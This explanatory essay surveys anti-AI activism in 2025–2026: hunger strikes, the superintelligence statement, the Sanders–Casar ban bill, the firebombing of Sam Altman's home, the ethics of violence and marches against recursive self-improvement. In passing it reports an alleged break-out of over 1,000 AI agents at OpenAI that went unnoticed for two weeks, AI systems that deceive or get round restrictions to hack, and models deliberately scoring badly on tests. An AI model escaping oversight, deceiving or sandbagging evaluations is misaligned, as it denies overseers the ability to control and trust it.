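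Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to the latest report, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Neither the six-week delay nor the 14-day wait meets any of his conditions, although the 14-day wait does concern what he was protesting against.

### Whether a hunger strike can work

Pho sees a gap between how urgent people in AI safety say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Many of them were uncomfortable with the 2025 strikes. One contributor to a forum for effective altruists was not sure how to tell a legitimate hunger strike from "delusional self-harm", but thought that Reichstadter's was closer to the second. The contributor argued that a hunger strike can work by forcing someone to act or by attracting attention. In the contributor's view, Reichstadter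 clearly could not force Anthropic to do anything, and the attention would come almost entirely from effective altruists and rationalists who already agreed with him, some of whom might be tempted to copy him.

Hunger strikes put most pressure on people who hold the striker prisoner. Nearly 2,500 migrants in American detention centres went on hunger strike between March and July 2020, and officials force-fed or force-hydrated dozens of detainees. The officials were responsible for keeping the strikers alive, so they could not simply ignore them. Anthropic had no such responsibility for a man on the pavement who was free to leave and eat. His death would have embarrassed the company badly, but he was taking vitamins and intended to live.

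Samin added that a hunger strike is meant to make its target look like a villain for refusing. It therefore needs a just demand that the target could reasonably accept, and he did not think these strikes had one. He called them "vibe-protesting", done by people who felt powerless and wanted to do something. Trazzi answered that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He had not called Hassabis a villain, he did not feel powerless, and his demand was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Trazzi was persuasive about the demand, but Samin replied that a hunger strike implies its target is a villain even if the striker never says so, which seems right. Someone else in the discussion asked how any protest against "causing human extinction" could avoid making its target look bad.

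They agreed to look back at the end of the year. On 8 January 2026, Trazzi released a 22-minute documentary, which he called the best follow-up he could give Samin. When he posted it, he cited coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside Google DeepMind (Trazzi, 2026, *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*).

This refutes the claim that only people who already agreed with the strikers would hear about the strikes. Most readers of The Telegraph are not effective altruists. Adil, a 28-year-old student who passed Google's building every day, was not one either. He told Waite that he had never seen anyone protest there and found the strike "really shocking and interesting". But being noticed is a modest achievement, and Trazzi was judging his own protest. Samin had said that he would partly change his mind if a report with a good message went viral in the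 United States, but most of the outlets that Trazzi lists are European.

Research on other kinds of protest does not settle whether hunger strikes work. Another forum contributor had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% sure that such protests work, but thought hunger strikes were too different for that evidence to apply. The contributor mainly complained that effective altruists were too quick to assume that protest is useless.

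The strikes most clearly affected other protesters. Trazzi said that he would not have been outside Google DeepMind without Reichstadter's example, and Sheremet then joined Trazzi. The forum contributor had predicted such imitation and counted it as a harm, and Trazzi's fainting shows that the harm was real. But Trazzi kept his demand after he gave up the fast. In 2026 he organised marches for a conditional pause, and Robin Sloan joined one of them because of this demand.

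## Petitions and bills to ban superintelligence

The hunger strikers wanted promises from chief executives, but a law would bind a company whether or not its chief executive agreed. Since October 2025, opponents of superintelligence have had a short text to present to legislators.

### A statement with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble mentions worries ranging from lost jobs and liberties to human extinction.

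Hundreds of public figures signed at the start, and more than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but did not sign this one, which asks for a law that would stop them from developing superintelligence.

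The range of signatories matters because a demand shared by Bannon and Rice is hard to dismiss as partisan, though a prince's signature is not evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

The condition about public buy-in requires ordinary people's consent. Even if every AI researcher agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people did not trust the researchers or did not want to live alongside machines so much cleverer than themselves. Under the statement, the silence of people who have never heard of superintelligence would count as refusal, whereas at present a company may build what it likes until somebody stops it.

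The signatories did not explain whose buy-in they meant or how anyone would measure it. The people at risk live everywhere, so a majority of Americans could hardly consent for all of them. A vote in each country's legislature would be the most practical test, though legislatures pass many laws that the public does not strongly support. The condition about scientific consensus is similarly unclear. Ben Goertzel argued in 2010 that researchers could learn how an AGI behaves only by building one, and anyone who agrees with him will doubt that scientists could reach a consensus on superintelligence while the law forbids it. They could study weaker systems, but they would have to agree on how much those reveal about a stronger one. The prohibition might last a few years or forever, so people who want either outcome can sign the statement.

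### Letters to lawmakers

ControlAI, an advocacy group in Britain and the United States, briefs politicians and their aides. Its website gives members of the public a ready-made message to send to their representatives, and the group has sponsored YouTube videos that direct viewers to the message.

In Britain, more than 100 of the roughly 1,450 members of both Houses of Parliament had backed ControlAI's campaign by December 2025. They supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which falls short of a ban. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, meaning that a backbencher, rather than the government, proposed it. Such bills seldom become law unless the government makes time for them.

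The group's American director, Connor Leahy, became known in 2019 for recreating OpenAI's model GPT-2 in his college dormitory. He told Democracy Now! that he had hoped to understand the system by building it, but found that he still didn't. He has since testified to Congress, where he says most people he talks to have not heard about the danger and are often very concerned once they do. He says lack of awareness is the main obstacle and asks citizens to contact their lawmakers.

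PauseAI's volunteers met with an Australian politician's office that had never heard from a constituent about AI. Legislators can easily discount emails drafted by a campaign group, but in an office like that even a few dozen form letters get noticed. They can put a subject on the agenda, though they are much less useful for deciding what a law should prohibit.

Leahy wants governments to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" in the way they forbid private companies to build nuclear bombs. The comparison helps explain his demand, because almost nobody thinks a company should be allowed to build bombs until one hurts someone. But a ban on superintelligence would be harder to write, because legislators would have to define it before anyone has seen it, whereas a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh.

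### What parents ask for

People who campaign about AI as parents have mostly asked for measures narrower than a ban. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine each had a teenage son who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and both testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages.

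Such a law could save children's lives, but it would not address the danger that Guido Reichstadter fears for his own children, because a company could verify every user's age while building a superintelligence.

In December 2025 more than 150 parents, some of whom had lost a child, wrote to New York Governor Kathy Hochul asking her to sign the RAISE Act without changes. ParentsTogether Action, a national parents' group, helped organise the letter. The bill required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The version legislators passed also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Hochul signed the bill only after legislative leaders agreed to weaken it.

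Legislators have understandably found it easier to act on testimony from parents like Garcia and Raine, who could tell senators what had already happened to their sons, than on forecasts from parents who fear extinction.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, had first tried to stop the construction of data centres. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting it until Congress passed a law on AI safety. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) begins with warnings from experts and industry leaders about "catastrophic consequences".

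On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Casar warned that superintelligence could risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", and complained that advanced AI was less regulated than the average food truck. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the July break-out at OpenAI. According to the release, more than 1,000 AI agents were involved and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also quoted AI companies' promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology outran its ability to operate it safely, OpenAI had said something similar, and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards.

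The definition of superintelligence changed before the bill reached Congress. In Sanders and Casar's published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would have included AGI. When they introduced the full text on 23 September, a system had to exceed human ability, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A system also counts if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. The prohibition is permanent and, unlike the one in the 2025 statement, has no conditions for lifting it.

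A ban on superintelligence alone would be difficult to enforce. The summary gives a new federal agency the job of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence, but if the opponents are right about the danger, officials who found a finished one might be unable to destroy it. The bill therefore also forbids systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six of them. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), they include the ability to:

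- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it;
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even for use inside a company. The clause also brings AGI back into the ban, since an AGI could do AI research.

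The bill would also pause work on other advanced systems (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same limit PauseAI proposes. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing anything to the public.

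This gives the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving posts in the department empty. If the president agreed with Trump, those posts could be filled within months by people who wrote permissive rules, and the pause would end before researchers had learned anything new about safety.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution.

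Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could turn out either very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

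### A "skinny bill" against self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 5 November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason quotes, he called a "skinny bill" against RSI "a really important priority" for the new Congress and said some Republicans might support it.

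In September, Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, had a similar idea, the Human Control Over AI Act. The planned bill would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government had safeguards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Unlike the larger bill, which would permanently ban a kind of machine, both men's proposals would temporarily ban a process.

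A ban on only recursive self-improvement (RSI) fits the opponents' argument well, because RSI is the stage at which they expect humans to lose control. It also leaves everyone else's use of AI alone. But it is hard to define when RSI begins. Claude models already write most of Anthropic's code, while people still choose the goals. If that counts as RSI, the ban would immediately stop work at every leading company. If RSI begins only when no human takes part, a company could avoid the ban by giving one employee a token role.

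Casar has not solved this problem. When asked how his ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. He could avoid part of the problem by regulating what companies do with their models. A law could allow a model that is good at programming but forbid its owner from letting it design or train a successor without human approval of each step. Inspectors would then need access to the companies' internal records, which is a major demand but less drastic than outlawing the model.

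Neither proposal is law. The Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, was unlikely to pass from the start because Republicans control Congress and members had failed to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) treats the bill, even if it fails, as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy.

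### Would the bill outlaw AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would cover today's AI models, based on its sponsors' own description of them. In the press release for the bill, Sanders and Casar said that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden traits. Schlangen admits that it is debatable whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that automate research, without that qualifier.

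He is right, and the list may reach even further than his examples. Nearly any chatbot can deceive somebody. The bill also forbids possession, so it could apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a hobbyist might escape the penalties, but an AI company that had published its own tests of a model's hacking skills could not claim it was unaware of the risk.

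Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was looking forward to "medical breakthroughs". The sponsors can also point out that the agency would have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies could repair an existing model instead of scrapping it. Companies might be able to remove knowledge of biological weapons, but removing the ability to do AI research is much harder, because a model uses the same programming skill to train a neural network as to build a shop's website.

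Schlangen also makes a weaker objection, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone cannot wait for the harm, since nobody would be left to prosecute. But the sponsors should tell the public how dangerous each trait must be before it becomes illegal, and the phrase "could lead to" does not specify this. Without that threshold, their best reply is that they want today's most capable models off the market, which they have not said.

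Daniel Castro, president of the think tank ITIF, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical progress, higher productivity and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Goertzel made the same point in 2010, when he accused his critics of killing his grandmother. The loss would be serious, and some patients who might otherwise have lived would die during a long pause. Whether that outweighs the danger depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is, and Castro gave no estimate in his statement. A ban would also spare much medical software, which would fall below the training limit and have none of the forbidden traits.

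### Would China carry on?

Trump made this objection bluntly at the United Nations the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", that America was leading China "by a lot", and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar said that people in the technology industry had also objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Amodei similarly said in December that the United States should pause only together with China.

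The objection depends on the winner controlling the superintelligence it builds, which the opponents deny will happen. If they are right, an American superintelligence would kill Reichstadter's children just as a Chinese one would, and his country would gain nothing by building it first. But if superintelligence can be controlled, Trump has a strong point, because a permanent American ban would eventually give a rival government a decisive advantage.

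If only the United States banned superintelligence, the ban would stop the companies that Trump thinks are far ahead, so it would probably delay superintelligence by at least as long as China needed to catch up. Chinese developers would also lose the chance to learn from new American models. But the danger that opponents fear would return unless the two governments used the delay to reach an agreement.

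The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on treaties to ban superintelligence everywhere, and the sponsors' summary also lists export controls. Sanders's data centre bill would go further and withhold advanced chips from countries without laws to protect humanity from AI. Chip controls can slow China down, but they may also make its government less willing to negotiate. Khanna and Steinhauser both wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Khanna asked for basic inspections and safety standards, and Steinhauser asked for a deal that was "enforceable, verifiable".

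If Trump is right about the size of America's lead, the United States could pause for a few months to negotiate and still be ahead if the talks failed. A permanent ban would not let it resume development, so a pause with a deadline for talks is easier to defend against the China objection than the bill is.

### Who pays for the alarm?

Critics of these campaigns often suspect that rich donors manufactured the fear. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", meaning the company was scaring officials into writing rules that suited it.

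The 2025 statement and the form letters reached so many people partly because a few very wealthy men funded organisations that promoted them. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million at the time. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices.

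It is harder to show that these men stand to profit. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested, so a ban on superintelligence would probably cost both of them money. Regulatory capture is more plausible with licensing, because an established company could afford the lawyers needed to get a federal charter under the Sanders and Casar bill, and a new competitor might not. But the same bill would first stop Anthropic from training its next model, and possibly from running its current ones.

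The fear also predates most of the money. Readers were begging Goertzel to stop in 2010, five years before Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on AI safety. PauseAI's budget was far too small to create much of this fear. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict regulation of AI, raised more than $100 million in 2025, several times what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2024. The money came largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. ITIF also takes money from technology companies.

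Donors have clearly amplified the alarm and have had some influence over which demands reach legislators. That is a reason to be careful with numbers that a campaign can buy. A member of Congress who receives a thousand identical emails after a sponsored video would learn more by calling ten of the senders.

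## Threats and violence

In November 2025 and April 2026, police dealt with two men who feared AI and had allegedly made threats or used violence. The people who signed petitions and lobbied for bills acted lawfully, and the protesters who chained OpenAI's doors broke the law but hurt no one.

### A co-founder disappears

Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI on the principle that its members would do anything short of violence. In November 2025, according to Goldman, he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Hall says Kirchner punched him. The group expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared days later.

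Other members feared that Kirchner might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to several of the company's San Francisco offices to "murder people". OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Everything known about the threat comes from other people, and no court has tested their accounts. Fear of what AI might do to his sister probably played some part, but he had also just lost his place in a group he had founded and was facing trial for the blockades. Either of these could have pushed him towards a crisis.

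Stop AI's members acted well in reporting their own co-founder. The group was about to present itself to a jury as peaceful, and they must have known the report would bring bad headlines.

In July 2026 the Israeli journalist Raphael Kahan (2026) wrote in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* ("Leader in the anti-AI movement disappears and activists prepare for war") that groups opposed to AI were worrying American security agencies. According to Kahan, the leader's disappearance had raised concern about a violent campaign against technology companies and their computing infrastructure. The disappearance is weak evidence of such a campaign, since nobody has established what happened to him.

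### The attack on Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, and prosecutors accuse him of both acts.

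His motive is better documented than Kirchner's because he was carrying a statement headed "Your Last Warning". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), in the statement he called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and admitted trying to kill one of them. He asked others to join him, and emailed a version to his former college the same day. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes his phrase "our impending extinction" from the federal complaint. He ended with a letter telling his intended victim to treat survival as "a sign from the divine".

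The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm. California prosecutors added two counts of attempted murder. *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack* (Hayek, 2026) reports that one count concerns Altman and the other a security guard at the house.

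The U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Moreno-Gama's appeal for others to join him suggests a political aim, although he threatened executives and investors rather than the government.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", as quoted in Newsday. She had earlier accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win a billionaire's support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and a fire at the gate is weaker evidence of that than a fire inside the house would be. The prosecution will therefore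 probably rely on his writings, and the defence on his state of mind when he wrote them.

In June, police were looking into whether he had had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant is treated. The defence was not asking for diversion at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, for 19 August. The federal case was also pending.

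### What he had to do with PauseAI and Stop AI

Both groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. He had been in contact with both, though.

He joined PauseAI's Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none of them "contained explicit calls to violence". In one, dated 3 December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that the server was public, that her group did its organising elsewhere, and that he never came any closer to an official role.

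His contact with Stop AI was shorter. He introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says it gave him a firm yes and that he then stopped posting, several months before the attack.

PauseAI could probably have done little more about the midnight message, because campaigners urge each other to act all the time and nearly always mean a march or a letter. The question on Stop AI's forum was a clearer warning sign, but the newcomer who asked it had made no threat and named no target, and some newcomers ask about the rules simply to avoid breaking them. Reporting every such question would overwhelm the police, though a moderator could at least ask privately what the newcomer had in mind. In Kirchner's case, by contrast, members knew him and had a specific reason to fear for specific people.

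The ban on talk of violence helps keep forum members from encouraging each other to commit it, but it also sends away people whom a calmer member might have dissuaded. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said some members had become anxious about being linked to the attack. She thought the attack made their work more important, because that work would "give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible for many frightened people, but Kirchner had helped create such an outlet, and by the group's account it was not enough for him.

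### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, whose office was also prosecuting Wynd Kaufmyn for the blockade, asked for less heated rhetoric about AI. KPRC's *FBI activity underway at Spring home reportedly tied to attack* (2026) quotes her as saying that a man could have lost his life "over differences of opinion".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, goes further and blames particular people. She told Goldman that when prominent figures such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone is "driven to extreme action". She thinks young, anxious followers looking for a purpose can be radicalised without anybody calling for violence. She cites a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that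 humanity cannot survive AI smarter than humans. Weiss-Blatt grants that Elmore never advocates violence, but says Elmore is "raising the stakes about doom".

Moreno-Gama's message about midnight resembles the title of that film, but the resemblance proves little. The Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists have used since 1947 to show how near they think humanity is to catastrophe, made midnight a common image. His own words do show that he had absorbed the movement's central claim, and Weiss-Blatt is probably right that he would not have picked Altman's house without it. His lawyer says he was psychotic. If so, that would not count against her argument, because she was talking about vulnerable people in particular, and people who lose touch with reality usually take the subject of their fears from the world around them.

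This doesn't mean the campaigners should have kept quiet. If AI may kill everyone, people need to hear about it, and some of those who hear will be unwell, as with warnings about climate change or nuclear war. Altman has also publicly warned of extinction, so by Weiss-Blatt's reasoning, he would be partly responsible for the attack on his own home. It is better to judge campaigners by whether they claim more than they know. Stop AI once put the risk above 99%, and the sign in the documentary expresses no doubt at all. Stating a risk as a certainty adds despair but no information, and a desperate person may conclude that they have nothing left to lose.

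Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book about extremism against technology, warns against lumping together groups that want to destroy technology by force and groups that want regulation or a pause. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the latter. He compares the present with the time of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. He says they objected to how employers were introducing the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. He advises governments and companies to engage with opponents of AI, because dismissing them as technophobes increases resentment.

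The Luddite comparison suits people who lose their jobs to AI better than it suits Moreno-Gama. The Luddites wanted better wages and terms of work, which an employer could have granted, whereas someone convinced of "impending extinction" may accept only a worldwide halt. The fear was also getting some political attention by April 2026. More than 100 British parliamentarians had backed binding regulation, and Elmore was on her way to meet members of Congress when the attack happened. Lubrano's advice is still sound, but engagement will do more for the many worried people than for the very few who are ready to kill.

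Two cases are too few to settle the dispute. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama both seem to have been in a personal crisis, and both had heard the argument that AGI could cause human extinction, but so have many people who never threatened anyone.

### Would the danger justify violence?

People often taunt opponents of AGI by saying that they would do much more than hold signs if they really believed AI would kill their children, which assumes that violence would help.

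The case for violence starts from self-defence. Most people accept that someone may use force, even deadly force, against an attacker when it is necessary to save an innocent life and proportionate to the danger. If AI might kill eight billion people, almost any harm to one person looks small by comparison.

The uncertainty of the danger does not by itself rule out using force to prevent it. If a man pointed a revolver with one loaded chamber at a child, a bystander could use force to stop him, although the gun would probably not go off. But stopping that man ends the danger, while an attack on a chief executive leaves the company, its staff, its computers and all its rivals in place, so it fails the requirement that force be necessary to save anyone. An attack at Altman's house also put at risk a security guard who had no part in creating the danger.

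The expected number of lives saved or lost through an attack depends on whether violence makes a halt to AGI development more or less likely. Some people defend violence on the grounds that lowering the chance of extinction by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Nobody has evidence that an attack would lower it by that much, and an attack that raised it by the same amount would cause 8,000 deaths on average.

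Violence probably makes a pause less likely. When Elmore landed in Washington, journalists asked her about the firebombing, and she complained of being "really smeared" with a connection to it. Politicians who might support a pause do not want to appear to give in to an arsonist. The movement also depends on employees of AI companies, who have supplied many of its most credible warnings and some of the endorsements for the Sanders and Casar bill. Threats to kill the people inside OpenAI's building endanger some of these employees.

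Yudkowsky opposes violence by individuals, partly because he thinks it would not work, but he accepts some use of force by governments. In a 2023 essay in TIME, he called for a treaty against large training runs that governments would enforce, by airstrike if necessary, against data centres that broke the rules. Critics have asked how he can accept such airstrikes but condemn a firebombing.

His position is consistent given what each kind of force could achieve. Governments acting together could stop every large training run, while an individual could delay one company at most. Under a treaty, developers would also know in advance what was forbidden and could avoid any attack by complying. Altman had no such rule to obey, and a stranger took it upon himself to judge him. One can still reject airstrikes because they might kill technicians and start a war, but that objection is different from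 the objection to private violence.

Letting sincere belief justify an attack would also endanger the campaigners. Someone could take Goertzel's half-joking remark about his grandmother seriously and calculate that a pause would lead to millions of deaths. If a sincere fear for one's family were enough, that person would have as much justification for attacking PauseAI's organisers as Moreno-Gama had for attacking Altman. A rule that forbids both attacks makes campaigners and chief executives safer.

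PauseAI and Stop AI forbid all violence, and Stop AI says its current leaders are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". In support of its blockades, Stop AI cites research by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns, mostly against governments, succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. This finding also lends some support to the policy of forbidding violence.

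If one violent act really would save everyone, the practical arguments against violence would no longer apply, and someone who judges acts only by their consequences would have to allow it. But the attacker would need to know that the machine was about to kill everyone, that nothing lawful could stop it and that the attack would. Nobody in 2026 knows any of these things. People in despair or psychosis are especially likely to think they do, which is a good reason for the groups to ban violence without exceptions.

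## Marches against self-improving AI in 2026

Nearly everyone who protested against AGI in 2026 did so peacefully, and many narrowed their demands over the year. In March they marched for a pause in all work on more capable models. By November some were asking for a ban only on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### From a pause to a ban on RSI

More than 300 people marched in London on 28 February. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* apparently describes the same march, outside the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and gives the organisers' estimate of up to 500 people.

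On 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race led nearly 200 people from Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. The marchers demanded only that every chief executive "publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development" if every other company did the same. SFist (2026) pointed out that the organisers had not explained what they wanted anyone to accomplish during the pause.

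Trazzi told reporters he was afraid of AI that could "automate AI research" and improve itself, because it might cause human extinction. Futurism quotes Guido Reichstadter, who also marched, as saying that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". A pause would have dealt with recursive self-improvement, but it was a broader demand than Trazzi's reason suggested, because it would also have stopped every other improvement to the leading models.

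In June 2026, Anthropic came close to accepting the marchers' demand. In its paper on AI that builds itself, the company committed to pausing if its leading rivals verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported this as a call for an industry-wide pause. The State of Brand called it "the cheapest kind of safety pledge", because the systems for checking on rivals did not exist and Anthropic conceded that they might take well over a decade to build. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the marchers' demand. On 11 July they marched again, from OpenAI to Anthropic. This time they asked each company to pause if every other major one "credibly" did so, as quoted in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), but they did not explain how anyone would establish credibility.

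The most widespread protest of the year was "Freeze AI Now", on 20 October. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August. Activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses for a freeze that would give the public and Congress time to set rules, but Congress did not pass one. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Bayview district, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A speaker from Stop the AI Race addressed them.

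### Why campaigners single out self-improvement

The campaigners' main argument is about speed. If people need twelve months to develop a new generation of AI, and each generation can develop the next twice as fast, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the tenth takes about seventeen hours. All ten take just under two years. Without the speed-up, they would take ten years, and people would have months to test each generation before it helped to build another. Ban RSI, the campaign behind the November protest at Anthropic, predicts "a hundred years of AI progress in a single year".

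Real research would not speed up so smoothly, because researchers have to wait for training runs and experiments, which a cleverer program can shorten only so far. If six of the twelve months were spent waiting, each generation would take at least six months, and ten would take about six years. Anthropic's experience suggests that such delays matter. Fortune reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, but METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Progress has accelerated much less than programming has, although the two figures cover different periods and more code is not always better.

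The other part of the argument is that people would no longer check each system before it built the next. Slower growth would help only if people used the extra time to do those checks, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to wait for them.

### A line at today's models

Ban RSI's preferred rules, set out in its *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* (2026), would let large AI companies keep using today's models for research, but nothing more powerful. Newer models would need safeguards that stopped them from doing AI research, even for the company's own staff, and testers would try to break those safeguards. Companies could still use powerful models for monitoring and safety research, as long as this clearly did not make AI more capable. Ideally, Ban RSI would make these rules part of an international treaty.

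Ban RSI's proposal avoids a problem with Greg Casar's similar idea, that of deciding how much human involvement stops research from counting as self-improvement. An inspector would need to know only which model a company had used and how capable it was. The campaign suggests measuring capability by an index of test scores, together with cost, and recognises that a company might make a model score badly on purpose.

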